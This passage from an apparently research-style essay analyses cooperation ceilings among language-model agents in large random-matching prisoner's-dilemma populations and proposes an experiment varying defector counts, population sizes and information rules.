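With no blocks and a 5% independent chance, the ceiling would be about 23%, so shared origin makes almost no difference at that level. Even a 1% chance is enough for the theorem to apply again. Prompts can easily change how a model plays, as several of the experiments with single models showed, so some independent variation seems likely wherever users write their own prompts.

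The theorem also assumes that Carol deviates alone. If identical copies with the same information all reach the same decision, 200 agents start defecting together and the count still looks normal, so the screen can't distinguish them from a block that was defective from the start. But they gain less than Carol would alone, because about a fifth of their encounters are with one another. If everyone else cooperates, each copy gains about 0.6 per period by defecting, compared with 1 for a lone defector.

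Showing each agent's developer would help others guard against developers whose copies all defect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all of developer A's copies defect, and that otherwise each copy has an independent 5% chance of defecting. If Carol meets one of A's copies and it defects, the chance that they all do rises to about 51%. If a second one defects, it rises to about 95%. If any copy cooperates, she can rule out that they all defect. She needs to keep track of five developers instead of 1,000 agents.

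The developer label does not deter defectors scattered among honest copies. If Carol defects, others see only that one of her developer's 200 copies did so, and about ten of those copies are expected to defect anyway. Excluding all 200 would punish about 190 honest agents for what the other ten do. Deterring Carol requires a name or record that belongs to her alone.

### The experiment still missing

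*CoopEval* combined models from different developers with random matching and records. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) matched language-model agents at random so that no pair met more than once, and let them gossip in public. No experiment has yet added agents that always defect and varied both their number and the population size.

The defectors should be simple programs, because a model with selfish instructions may still respond to its partners. Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 would cover the range where the theories' predictions differ. A δ of 0.98 would make games last 50 rounds on average, long enough for defection to spread through 1,000 agents. A game of that size and length needs 50,000 decisions, about as many as Tewolde and colleagues collected in total. Affonso's 826,990 decisions would be enough for about 16 such games.

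The experimenter could test the anti-folk theorem as proposed for human groups, keeping the average share of defectors at 5% and changing only what the agents know about the number of defectors. In some populations of 1,000, the agents would learn that exactly 50 are defectors. In others, they would learn that each agent has an independent 5% chance of being a defector, and in the rest, that there are either 100 defectors or none, with equal odds. All agents would see a public count of defections. With G and L at 1, the theorem limits cooperation by rational agents to about 23% when the chances are independent and sets no limit in the other two cases. For 100 agents with independent chances, the limit is about 71%.

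If language models cooperated more than this, the theorem would still hold, but the models would not be the payoff-maximising agents it describes. If they cooperated equally in all three cases, uncertainty about the number of defectors would not be driving their behaviour.

Each population should also play under several information rules: no identities, the partner's developer only, a permanent name for each agent, and a record of the partner's recent actions. At a δ of 0.98 and with 5% defectors, separate grim triggers can deter cheating in populations of up to about 47, so names without communication should be enough to deter it among 10 agents but not among 100. When agents see a record of the partner's actions, the experimenter would set L above G in some games and below it in others, because Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation only when L is larger.

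Every agent has to see the same number of past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that groups of three agents running GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47% of the time in a public goods game when all three saw the last two rounds. When one of them saw up to 80 rounds instead, the rate fell to 28%. A mixed group whose agents saw different amounts of history could therefore cooperate less for reasons unrelated to who developed the models. The prompts and model versions also need to stay fixed. Each model should play under every rule in a group of its own copies, as a benchmark for the mixed groups.

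The results should leave out the programmed defectors' own choices, which lower the average even when no other agent reacts to them. Recording who met whom would help distinguish agents that defect as punishment from agents that defect because they have no incentive to cooperate. Testing whether users copy each other would need a further stage in which they could switch models after each game. Because one defection can affect everyone in a population, each game counts as a single observation, and two games per condition would again be too few.
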